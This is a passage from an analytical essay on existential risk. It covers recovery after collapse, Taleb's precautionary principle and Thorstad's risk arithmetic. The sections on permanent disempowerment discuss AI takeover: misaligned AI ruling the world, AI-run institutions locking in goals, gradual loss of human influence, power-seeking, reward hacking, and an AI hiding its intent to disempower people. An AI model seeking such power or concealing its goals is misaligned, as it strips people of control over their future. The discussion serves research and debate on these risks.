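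For that case there are only estimates. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, considers three disasters:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction within about a generation |
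|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She argues that survivors could live on the food and other supplies left behind by the dead while they learned to farm, fish or forage. She estimates that this "grace period" would last between one and ten years in the mildest case. A population needs only about 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, and falling below that number would not make extinction certain. For example, the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

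Scattered survivors also give humanity many separate chances to avoid extinction. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, where each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45% because fewer groups have to die out, but she finds it implausible that groups of that size would be so likely to do so.

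This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If there were also a 5% chance that one pathogen or one failed climate would kill every group, the total would be at least 5%, which is more than 150 times Rodriguez's figure. She acknowledges that correlated fates would make her calculations too optimistic. She thinks the chance of extinction passes 50% as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000, even before allowing for damage to infrastructure or the climate.

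She also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. So even if she is right, she has shown only that collapse probably would not lead directly to extinction within a generation or so. Survivors might remain hunters or subsistence farmers indefinitely, and whether that is acceptable depends on the standard of value used.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry might take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows roughly 2,000 years to reach established farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial society and another 500 to industrialize. The estimates for each stage come from different societies, since no single society is known to have gone through every stage at that pace. The estimate for the earliest stage also rests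 partly on population downturns, which are a poor proxy for the invention of farming.

Jehn also assumes favourable conditions, such as the stable, warm climate of the last 11,700 years. Modern humans lived without farming for most of their history, so the step to agriculture may be unlikely to happen again soon. Industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, and later civilizations would have much less easily reached coal, though they would find refined metal in the ruins. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely if the Earth is not too badly damaged, but is unsure about anything beyond that.

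In his chapter on collapse and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. This matters for the absorbing-state test because a society could rebuild its factories and still be under a tyranny that never ends.

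Computer models do not settle whether a real collapse would be permanent. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years and find that civilization is technologically active for between about 38% and 100% of its lifespan. In their model, exhausted resources or a random disaster can cause a collapse. The society then lies dormant for a set period, at most about a century in the baseline settings, after which the model restores part of its resources. Every collapse leads to recovery, given enough time, because Blanco and colleagues built recovery into the rules. They also chose the settings to fit their scenarios rather than basing them on observation. The model can show which assumptions matter most, mainly how fast resources run out and how much comes back.

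In the three-state chain, collapse is a damaged state, so the question is whether recovery or ruin comes first. If the recovery rate *r* and the hazard *h* stay constant, the chance of recovering first is *r*/(*r* + *h*). For the fish stock in that example, it was 0.10/0.11, or 91%. Treating Jehn's 5,000 years as a yearly recovery rate of 1 in 5,000, and assuming a yearly extinction hazard of 1 in 10,000, gives a collapsed civilization only a two in three chance of recovering first. Recovery is so slow that a hazard that looks tiny over a lifetime adds up to a serious risk.

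Collapse with survivors is therefore probably not absorbing over 10,000 years, unless the disaster has ruined the climate or the soil, or another disaster comes before recovery. Over 1,000 years, a fall back to hunting and gathering would probably count as absorbing if only industrial society is acceptable. A loss of several thousand years is also the kind of lasting but escapable harm William MacAskill writes about, and it needs a separate test.

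### What could make disempowerment permanent

Permanent disempowerment is absorbing by definition, so the test is informative only if we apply it to disempowerment that isn't assumed to be permanent. Suppose people have lost control of their civilization but are still alive. Throughout history, rulers have died, heirs have quarrelled and armies have changed sides. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain what would prevent such changes from ever giving people their influence back.

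Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer one explanation. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They make no claim that anyone is likely to do so. Their argument has three parts:

1. **The goals survive intact.** A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about what its authors meant. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, either artificial or copied from a human brain, and consult it about cases that the founders never imagined. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to find and repair damage, would make copying mistakes extremely unlikely, and copies in many places would protect against local accidents.

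2. **The institution keeps pursuing them.** Human officials have ambitions and loyalties of their own, but AI systems could do all the work instead, if developers learned how to give them the intended goals. In case their values shifted with experience, the institution could restart old copies to judge difficult decisions, reset its workers often or go by the majority vote of many systems. A very cautious institution could even halt philosophy or technological progress to keep out unsettling ideas.

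3. **Nothing outside stops it.** Here Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could spread backups across the Earth and use energy sources that don't need sunlight, so that it could outlast an asteroid winter. Loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for rivals. The exceptions are more powerful aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and a physical disruption of the whole universe.

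To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly chance of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million. No historical record could support a figure that low, so the claim depends entirely on the mechanism. The mechanism is at least the right kind of argument, because it explains why the usual ways out would no longer be available.

However, lock-in need not be ruin. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, and they note that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive. An institution that guaranteed free elections for a million years would be locked in but would leave people in charge. Under a permanent human dictatorship, all but a few people would lose their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be distributed, so whoever applies the test has to decide whether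 such a dictatorship counts as the disempowerment of humanity.

### The gradual route

Permanent disempowerment might happen without a dominant institution, or even a plan. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people to work, think and take part. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence protects us more than we realize. For example, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, so people have money to spend and businesses make what people want.

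If AI does the work more cheaply, that protection weakens. A firm that keeps people in charge of slow decisions loses business to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes them richer still. Each change makes the next harder to resist, even if nobody wanted the result.

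Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich, through dividends or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people, but an automated economy might not. Absolute disempowerment could therefore lead to extinction, which would end any remaining chance of recovery.

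This explains how people could lose influence better than it explains why they could never regain it. During relative disempowerment, people might still own companies, vote and have enough money to organize. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", but that depends on whether each of those means fails before anyone uses it. Their mechanism suggests that people have to act while the institutions they would use still respond to them, which may be when most people feel prosperous.

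### Would the exits really stay closed?

The argument that a dominant institution could lock in its goals does not apply directly to a world of several equal powers, because any of them might overthrow another and discard its goals. But in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, competition also causes people to lose influence. Rival AI-run states might replace one another forever, like the two tyrannies that form a closed set, without any of them giving that influence back. Rivalry could reverse the loss only if some rival gained by restoring people's influence, perhaps because it still needed human workers or soldiers.

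The AI systems' values might also change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that AGI might store its values as humans seem to, in habits and intuitions that new experiences can alter. They think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate this drift if it wanted to, which leaves a considerable chance that it could not. Drift would not necessarily help people, since most changes in a ruler's values would not lead it to hand over power. Over a million years, though, even such a rare change might happen, and humans could benefit if any were still alive.

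If developers never learn to control the goals of AI systems, the argument for lasting institutions fails at its second step. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if developers kept building more capable systems anyway, misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could end up ruling the world. Such a world might change a great deal and still exclude people from power. Whether that exclusion was permanent would depend less on whether goals were faithfully preserved than on whether AI systems kept their advantage over humans.

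Thorstad questions whether AI systems would seek that kind of power. Many arguments for AI takeover rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with many different goals will pursue power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad points out that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments from instrumental convergence must show that many AI systems would pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

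He then asks whether imperfect training would produce such systems. He accepts that it can produce odd behaviour, as when an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that a slightly wrong goal is not enough, because the system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achieving it outweighed the harm. Thorstad finds no example of an error nearly that large, and notes that many of the commonly cited examples involve very simple systems. He also argues that formal theorems about power-seeking do not establish the strong claim.

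Thorstad's criticism identifies a real difference between wanting something and wanting it regardless of the consequences, but his positive evidence is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for research, and the model refused on moral grounds. A sensible answer in a conversation is poor evidence of how a much more capable system would act with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell us.

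Even if he is right, his argument mainly lowers the probability of one route to disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment needs no AI system that seeks power, and people could deliberately set up a lasting institution of the kind *AGI and Lock-in* describes. His argument also bears on whether disempowerment would be permanent. AI systems that did not care much about keeping power might return it when people asked, so anyone who claims permanence should explain why the systems would refuse, or why nobody would be able to ask.

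### Verdicts

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failure to recover by a given date does not prove that a loss is permanent. If a civilization has not rebuilt after 500 years, or people have lived under AI rule for a century, an assessor should report that fact and not call the loss irreversible on that ground alone. A low estimated chance of recovery does not show that an endpoint has been reached either, because the estimate may be wrong and unlikely recoveries sometimes happen.

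The confidence levels below are rough judgements based on the evidence above and use a 10,000-year horizon. The standard for humanity is a world in which people are alive, can meet their needs and have a real say in their future.

| Outcome | Confidence that it is absorbing | Assumption that carries the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Very high for humanity, low for life on Earth, and unclear for minds in general | No surviving mind would be both able and willing to recreate humans |
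| Collapse with survivors | Low, but higher if the disaster ruins the climate or soil | Survivors can still farm, and no second disaster or lasting tyranny prevents an acceptable recovery |
| Loss of human influence, with people still alive | Low while people can still use courts, votes or property to regain it; moderate if AI systems no longer need people and control the means of force | Neither rivalry nor changing values among the AI systems would ever give people a way back |

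## Adding up small risks of ruin

Nearly all proposed acts that could destroy humanity have only a tiny chance of doing so, but people propose many of them. A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus every working day takes the same small risk about 250 times a year, so the people who oversee it need to know the combined risk.

Taleb and colleagues built their case for precaution on this sum. They imagine someone who takes a tiny one-off risk of ruin and survives. If that risk was reasonable, taking an identical one again seems reasonable too. They write that anyone who keeps taking such risks will "eventually go bust with probability 1", and conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

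### How fast the risk grows

Suppose that each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, and that the exposures are independent, so the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of ruin within *n* exposures is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that gave the chance of escaping a tyranny within a number of years. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 10,000 as their example, which gives these figures:

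| Exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,050 | 99% |

Multiplying *p* by *n* is accurate enough while the total risk is small. When the total is larger, this overstates the risk because it counts exposures that would come after ruin. At 10,000 exposures, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

How much the accumulated risk matters depends on how often the exposures occur. The chance of ruin reaches 50% in 19 years at one exposure a day, but takes longer than recorded history to get there at one a year.

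If the hazard is known and constant, past survival doesn't change the future risk. Someone who has survived 6,931 exposures has a 50% chance of ruin in the next 6,931, the same as at the start. But the next exposure still carries a risk of only 0.01%. Taleb and colleagues draw a conclusion about accepting one such risk from a fact about accepting every one, and that doesn't follow. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has not agreed to 10,000 operations. Their argument does show that "it's only 1 in 10,000" is a poor defence of a routine practice, because someone could say the same before every repetition.

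### When eventual ruin is not certain

Eventual ruin is certain unless the hazard falls fast enough. Let *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on be the hazards of successive exposures. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…, and if no hazard equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite. A constant hazard gives an infinite sum, so ruin is certain. If the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, perhaps because the operators learn from every run, the sum is 2 in 10,000, and the chance of ruin is about 0.02% even over infinitely many exposures.

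If the hazard falls more slowly, going 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and so on, the sum is infinite and ruin is mathematically certain. This is of no practical concern, because the chance of ruin doesn't reach 50% until after about 10^3010 exposures, and fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

Gamblers can also survive an endless series of risky bets. Suppose a gambler starts with 10 units, bets one unit at a time at even odds and wins each bet with probability 0.55. Let *x* be the probability that he ever falls one unit below his present level. He can do so by losing the next bet, with probability 0.45, or by winning it, with probability 0.55, and then later falling two units, with probability *x*². So *x* = 0.45 + 0.55*x*². The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, and the second is the right one when he is more likely to win a bet than lose it. To go broke he has to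 fall by one unit ten times, so his probability of ever being ruined is (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%. If he starts with 20 units, it is about 2%. In a fair game, where he wins half his bets, ruin is certain.

The favourable odds protect him because his winnings tend to carry him away from zero, so the hazard tends to fall as he plays. Whether he should bet more than one unit as he gets richer is a question about growth rates, which ergodicity economics addresses. A society that stores grain and trains doctors may gain some of the same protection. But a reserve works only against losses that arrive a little at a time. If every bet also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the casino burns down with all his money in it, eventual ruin is certain again, however rich he becomes. Taleb and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of risk.

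Often nobody knows whether there is any hazard at all. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1% hazard each time someone uses it. The probability of eventual ruin is then 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is safe. The probability of ruin within 500 uses is just under 50%, but putting the average hazard of 0.5% into the formula for independent exposures wrongly gives 92%.

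In this case a clean record is evidence that the technology is safe. The probability of surviving 100 uses is 1 if the technology is safe and 0.99^100, or about 37%, if each use carries a 1% risk of ruin. By Bayes' rule, 100 safe uses lower the probability that the hazard is 1% from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. The estimated chance of ruin on the next use falls from 0.5% to 0.27%, although the technology itself hasn't changed.

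Taleb and colleagues compare trusting a clean record to playing Russian roulette again because the last round went well. They are right that short records prove little about small hazards. If a practice is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per use, then 100 safe uses lower the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 49.75%. It takes about 10,000 safe uses to lower it to 27%. They do accept a long enough record as evidence of safety. They consider natural variation practically safe because the Earth has survived trillions of variations a day for 3 billion years. But people can look back on such a record only from a planet that survived, so it is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

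Dependence between exposures also changes the total. Suppose 10,000 power stations share a design that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that would ruin everyone. The total risk is 0.01%. If each station had its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the formula would give 63%. Shared danger makes ruin less likely here because a single failure would be enough, but it made extinction more likely in Rodriguez's estimate for scattered groups of survivors, where every group had to die out.

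### Which risks the argument covers

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system. Someone who crosses the road carelessly may die, but the mistake doesn't spread, and other people may learn from it. Taleb and colleagues call it an "inappropriate ego trip" to equate such a risk with one to civilization. Bankruptcies, power cuts and epidemics, by contrast, pass from one part of a system to the next unless a barrier stops them. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can study a system's connections to tell whether harm could spread, even if they can't predict what the harm would be.

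They also ask whether the possible losses have thin or fat tails, which means roughly whether one extreme event can outweigh all the others together. Body weight has a thin tail because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth has a fat tail because one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined. They define a fat tail formally using two independent draws, *X*₁ and *X*₂, from the same distribution. The tail is fat if *P*(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / *P*(*X*₁ > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows. The limit is 2 because, with a fat tail, a very large total almost always comes from one huge draw, and either draw can be the huge one.

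Connections between risks tend to make extreme losses more likely. Many local harms average out when they are independent, but when one bank's failure brings down the next, a single shock can account for most of the total harm. The 2008 financial crisis followed about two decades of calm, which misled people who relied on past data.

Combining the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
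|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

Fat tails also change how doubt about a forecast should affect a decision. Someone who distrusts a forecast should expect a wider range of outcomes, including worse ones. With thin tails this hardly matters. In Taleb and colleagues' example, the chance of ruin rises only from 10^−40 to 10^−30. With fat tails the chance starts much higher and rises noticeably. People who distrust climate models therefore have more reason to cut emissions, if their doubts widen the range of outcomes without changing the expected one, as Taleb and colleagues assume. The argument would not hold for someone with good evidence that the models exaggerate warming.

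People can use the four cases to decide where to look for ruin, but they still have to test whether a state is absorbing, meaning there is no way out of it. The 2008 crisis, for example, was systemic and fat-tailed, but the world economy recovered.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. People normally use what they learn from one disaster to prepare for the next, but they can't do that after ruin. Taleb and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the proposer and set the standard at "scientific near-certainty". The statistician Andrew Gelman sympathizes with treating widely shared risks separately, but in a 2015 blog post he is sceptical of the phrases "burden of proof" and "near-certainty". To him, they resemble looking at only one side of a bet.

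The claim about late evidence is also too broad. In the three-state chain, a sound fish stock can't die out without first becoming damaged, so biologists could measure how often stocks collapse and recover long before any went extinct. Only ruin that strikes a sound system in one jump, like the casino fire, gives no such warning, and even then an inspector can assess the risk by checking the wiring.

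### Counting permanent harm as infinite

Taleb and colleagues add a claim about value to get from a small probability of ruin to "avoid at all costs". They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as infinitely bad. Any probability of infinite harm above zero gives an infinite expected harm. They say that gains are "necessarily finite", so no gain can justify any risk of ruin.

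This reasoning fails when someone has to compare two risky options. If one carries a 1 in 2 chance of ruin and the other 1 in a billion, both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. There is also no perfectly safe option, because people who do nothing could still die in an asteroid impact or a pandemic. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are "practically of probability zero", which is reasonable. But the decision then depends on which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help to settle that.

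The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), agrees that tolerance for true ruin should be close to zero, but thinks it should be above zero. He imagines an experiment that could provide cheap, clean fusion power, with a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. Novella would go ahead, partly because fusion would reduce other dangers such as climate change. If any of those dangers has even a slight chance of ending in ruin, refusing the experiment also has an infinite expected loss.

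It is also unclear why only harm can be infinite. If destruction is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, then a benefit that lasts forever, such as the end of a disease, should be infinitely good. One of Gelman's readers made a similar point about modified crops. An infinite gain minus an infinite loss is undefined, so the sum gives no answer.

The loss from ruin is finite if the future is finite, because ruin destroys only the continuation value, which is the value of everything that could still have happened. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) notes that humanity can only reach a finite amount of space. Another of Gelman's readers argued that the total well-being of everyone who will ever live is bounded, so ruin stops it from growing but doesn't make it minus infinity. On that view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

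Even a future with no fixed end can have a finite expected value. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries a constant hazard *r*. Thorstad adds up the value of future centuries, weighted by the chance of reaching each one:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a hazard of 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

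Taleb and colleagues therefore have trouble claiming both that ruin is certain and that it would destroy a future of infinite expected value. With a constant hazard, ruin is eventually certain, but the future's expected value is finite. If the hazard falls fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving forever, the expected value can be infinite, but ruin is not certain. Both claims hold only between these two cases, as with the hazard that takes 10^3010 exposures to reach an even chance of ruin.

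Treating extinction as a finite loss is strict enough for most purposes. If humanity can expect another million years at about today's value, a one in a million risk of extinction carries an expected loss of one full year of that value, and very few projects are worth that much. A finite loss is also consistent with Taleb and colleagues' correct point that destroying all of humanity is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because survivors could still have a future.

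### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues are more lenient about nuclear power than about modified crops because scientists have studied meltdowns and radiation extensively, and the harm from local use would not be global. They think governments can judge small-scale use by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They take nuclear waste seriously, since some of it stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and would apply the precautionary principle to large-scale use. They also disclose that Taleb accepted lecture fees from a US nuclear industry association in 2011.

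They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, even in small amounts. Modified plants can cross with wild ones and spread, so nobody can be sure a mistake will stay contained. Almost 90% of US corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified in 2014, so a mistake would also reach nearly everyone's food. Large fields of a single crop can also fail together, as potatoes did in the 19th-century famine.

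Taleb and colleagues contrast genetic engineering with traditional breeding, in which farmers make small changes, try them locally and drop the harmful ones over many generations. Genetic engineers can move a gene from a fish to a tomato, and growers can plant the result widely before anyone has tested it for long.

Biologists at the University of Georgia's Parrott Lab take the argument to be about a worldwide crop failure, in which modified genes make one crop so attractive that farmers everywhere plant it, and then a disease destroys it. They reply that no plant species grows everywhere, because varieties have to suit the local soil, temperature and day length. They add that few if any plant diseases can thrive everywhere, and that farmers can protect their crops with chemicals while breeders develop resistant varieties. An unmodified plant could cause the same disaster in theory, but they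 put the odds for any plant at almost zero.

Others object that "genetically modified" doesn't describe a single kind of risk. In *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), the philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue compares two kinds of herbicide-tolerant maize. Engineers made one by inserting a gene, and breeders made the other by causing mutations, which the law doesn't count as genetic modification. Tagliabue wants regulators to assess every new variety case by case, regardless of how it was made. Conventional breeding has gone wrong too, producing the highly toxic Lenape potato.

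In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014), a reply to a biologist's criticism of their paper, Taleb and colleagues say they classify methods by how uncertain the results are. They cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked breeding and engineering methods by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest methods involve genetic engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, as in Tagliabue's second kind of maize, and one way of inserting genes from a closely related species ranks as safer than ordinary cross-breeding between such species. They answer that the ranking is about effects on genes, whereas they worry more about whole organisms and ecosystems. That may be a fair reason to distrust the ranking, but it also makes the report poor support for a sharp line between breeding and engineering.

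Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, who wrote *The Precautionary Principle*, later narrowed their target. On their project page, they say that by "GMOs" they mean transgenics, which involve transferring genes, and that these form a distinct class of risk. This definition excludes some of Tagliabue's examples, such as peanuts in which scientists have only switched off the gene that causes allergies, but it doesn't explain why every gene transfer should carry a risk of ruin.

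Taleb and colleagues think biologists are the wrong people to ask. They say a gambler who wants to understand roulette consults a probability theorist, not a carpenter who knows how to build the wheel, and they call the opposite view the "carpenter fallacy". Gelman liked the comparison, but one of his readers pointed out that anyone who wants to know whether a wheel is fair should look at how it is made. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* works for any *p*, including zero, so someone who knows about plants has to supply *p*.

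Taleb allows for that sort of evidence. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, he says that a rational critic could show that a risk has thin tails or no systemic effects. The claim that neither crops nor their diseases can spread everywhere is an objection of this kind.

Charles also wrote that nobody had ever reported harm to human health from the process of genetic modification. Taleb and colleagues dispute this, mentioning pesticide residues and a study that found toxic substances in mothers' blood. They add that their principle doesn't require evidence of harm. But another of Gelman's readers observed that residues in food, even if harmful, are not ruin. The writer David Ropeik argues in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite points to the kind of ruin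 their principle requires.

Novella objects that modified crops are like falls from one foot, which never add up to a fall from a hundred. He adds that even invasive species, which he considers far riskier, do terrible local damage without bringing down the whole ecosystem. Taleb and colleagues themselves say that small shocks don't add up in a system that can recover. Their example is a coffee cup, which survives millions of faint tremors but breaks in one big earthquake. They could reply, though, that the chance of one very bad crop does add up, which is true if each new crop has some chance of being catastrophic. The disagreement is therefore about whether *p* is above zero, and by how much.

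The crop argument also has a logical gap. Taleb and colleagues say that once modified plants have crossed with wild ones, nobody can disentangle them, which leads to "irreversible system-wide effects with unknown downsides". This shows only that the change can't be undone. To show ruin, they would have to argue that every future with those genes in the wild is bad, and they don't. On the evidence they give, modified crops belong in ordinary risk management, which can still be strict.

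Banning genetically modified crops also has risks. Novella points out that feeding seven billion people (the population when he wrote) takes land, fertilizer and pesticides, and that without modified crops farmers would rely more on other methods. Taleb and colleagues call talk of famine a "deceitful strategy", like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and say that the corn burned as ethanol in the US could feed two-thirds of a billion people. That is a good reason to burn less corn, but it doesn't show that the next drought or plant disease will be manageable without new crops.

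Alan Forrester goes further in *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019). Drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, he argues that what people already do may contain mistakes that could destroy civilization, so avoiding change isn't safe, and the only remedy is to find and fix problems faster. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology to counter it. That works for dangers people created, but not for natural ones such as an asteroid. When both action and inaction carry some risk of ruin, people need a rule for trading one risk against the other.

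### Risk per century and risk over all centuries

A figure for the risk of ruin means little without the period it covers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk, the risk in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance that ruin happens at least once over many centuries. If the risk per century is constant, we can use the formula for repeated exposures to calculate the cumulative risk from it.

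Thorstad's main example comes from Bostrom's 2013 article. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives. He infers that even a seemingly tiny reduction in existential risk, one-millionth of one percentage point (10^−8), would be worth at least 10^8 lives.

Thorstad replies that the change is tiny only when measured as cumulative risk. A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Many people who study the subject put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. Starting from that level, Bostrom's small reduction would require cutting the risk in every century by a factor of about 100,000. People alive today may be able to reduce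 the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably not in the millionth century.

Estimates of the value of removing one danger can also be too high if they ignore the others. Thorstad re-examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable case, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents. They assume that people who avoid a biological catastrophe will go on living for a million years. If all existential risks together come to 20% a century, humanity would probably die out from something else long before then, and the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. That may still be good value, but Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

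Thorstad is probably right about the arithmetic, but the number of future people is very uncertain. He cites demographers whose projections imply that only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at a low level. Bostrom's figure is several hundred thousand times higher. Anyone who estimates how bad a risk of ruin is therefore has to state how many future people they assume.

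### Is the danger temporary?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a higher risk of extinction doesn't make it more valuable to reduce this century's risk if the risk stays high afterward, contrary to what people often assume. With a constant risk *r* and a constant value *v* per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds a value of *fv*, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove this century, but also a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore add only one century's value.

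More optimistic assumptions help less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last, with the tenth worth ten times the first, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% adds only half the value of the present century. Even reducing the risk by 90% in every future century would add only 45 centuries' worth of value.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary, so that the risk is high for a few centuries and then low for those who survive. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined civilizations on many worlds discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some survive by learning what to limit, and others perish.

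The table applies Thorstad's formula to several versions of this hypothesis. The risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period, and the last column gives the value of cutting this century's risk to 18%. Values are in centuries like the present one.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk per century | Expected value of the future | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20% | 4 | 0.1 |
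| 20 centuries | 1% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | 119 | 3 |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 65 | 1.6 |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 6,401 | 160 |

The cut is worth a great deal only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching the safe period. If it ends sooner but every later century still carries a 1% risk, survivors can expect only about 100 more centuries.

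Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Believing that people will learn to manage new technologies is not enough, because they would have to reduce the risk to almost nothing and keep it there while other people kept inventing things. The lasting institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* describes might do that. But an institution strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years could also make a tyranny permanent, which would be another kind of ruin.

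Even someone who shares Thorstad's doubts can't rely on the first row alone, because the hazard is uncertain. Suppose a person gives the last row a 10% chance and permanent danger a 90% chance. The expected value of the cut is 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries, and almost all of it comes from the last row, which the person thinks is unlikely. Some philosophers distrust any calculation in which a small probability of an enormous future outweighs everything else, and Thorstad lists this among the objections to relying on infinite values.

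## Checking whether expected values mislead: ergodicity economics

An expected value can depend almost entirely on an outcome that probably won't happen, as in the last example above. Ergodicity economics starts from a simple gamble in which the expected value rises forever while almost everyone who plays loses all or nearly all their money. Its supporters conclude that people should usually care about what happens to one gambler over time rather than the average over many gamblers.

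### Peters's coin

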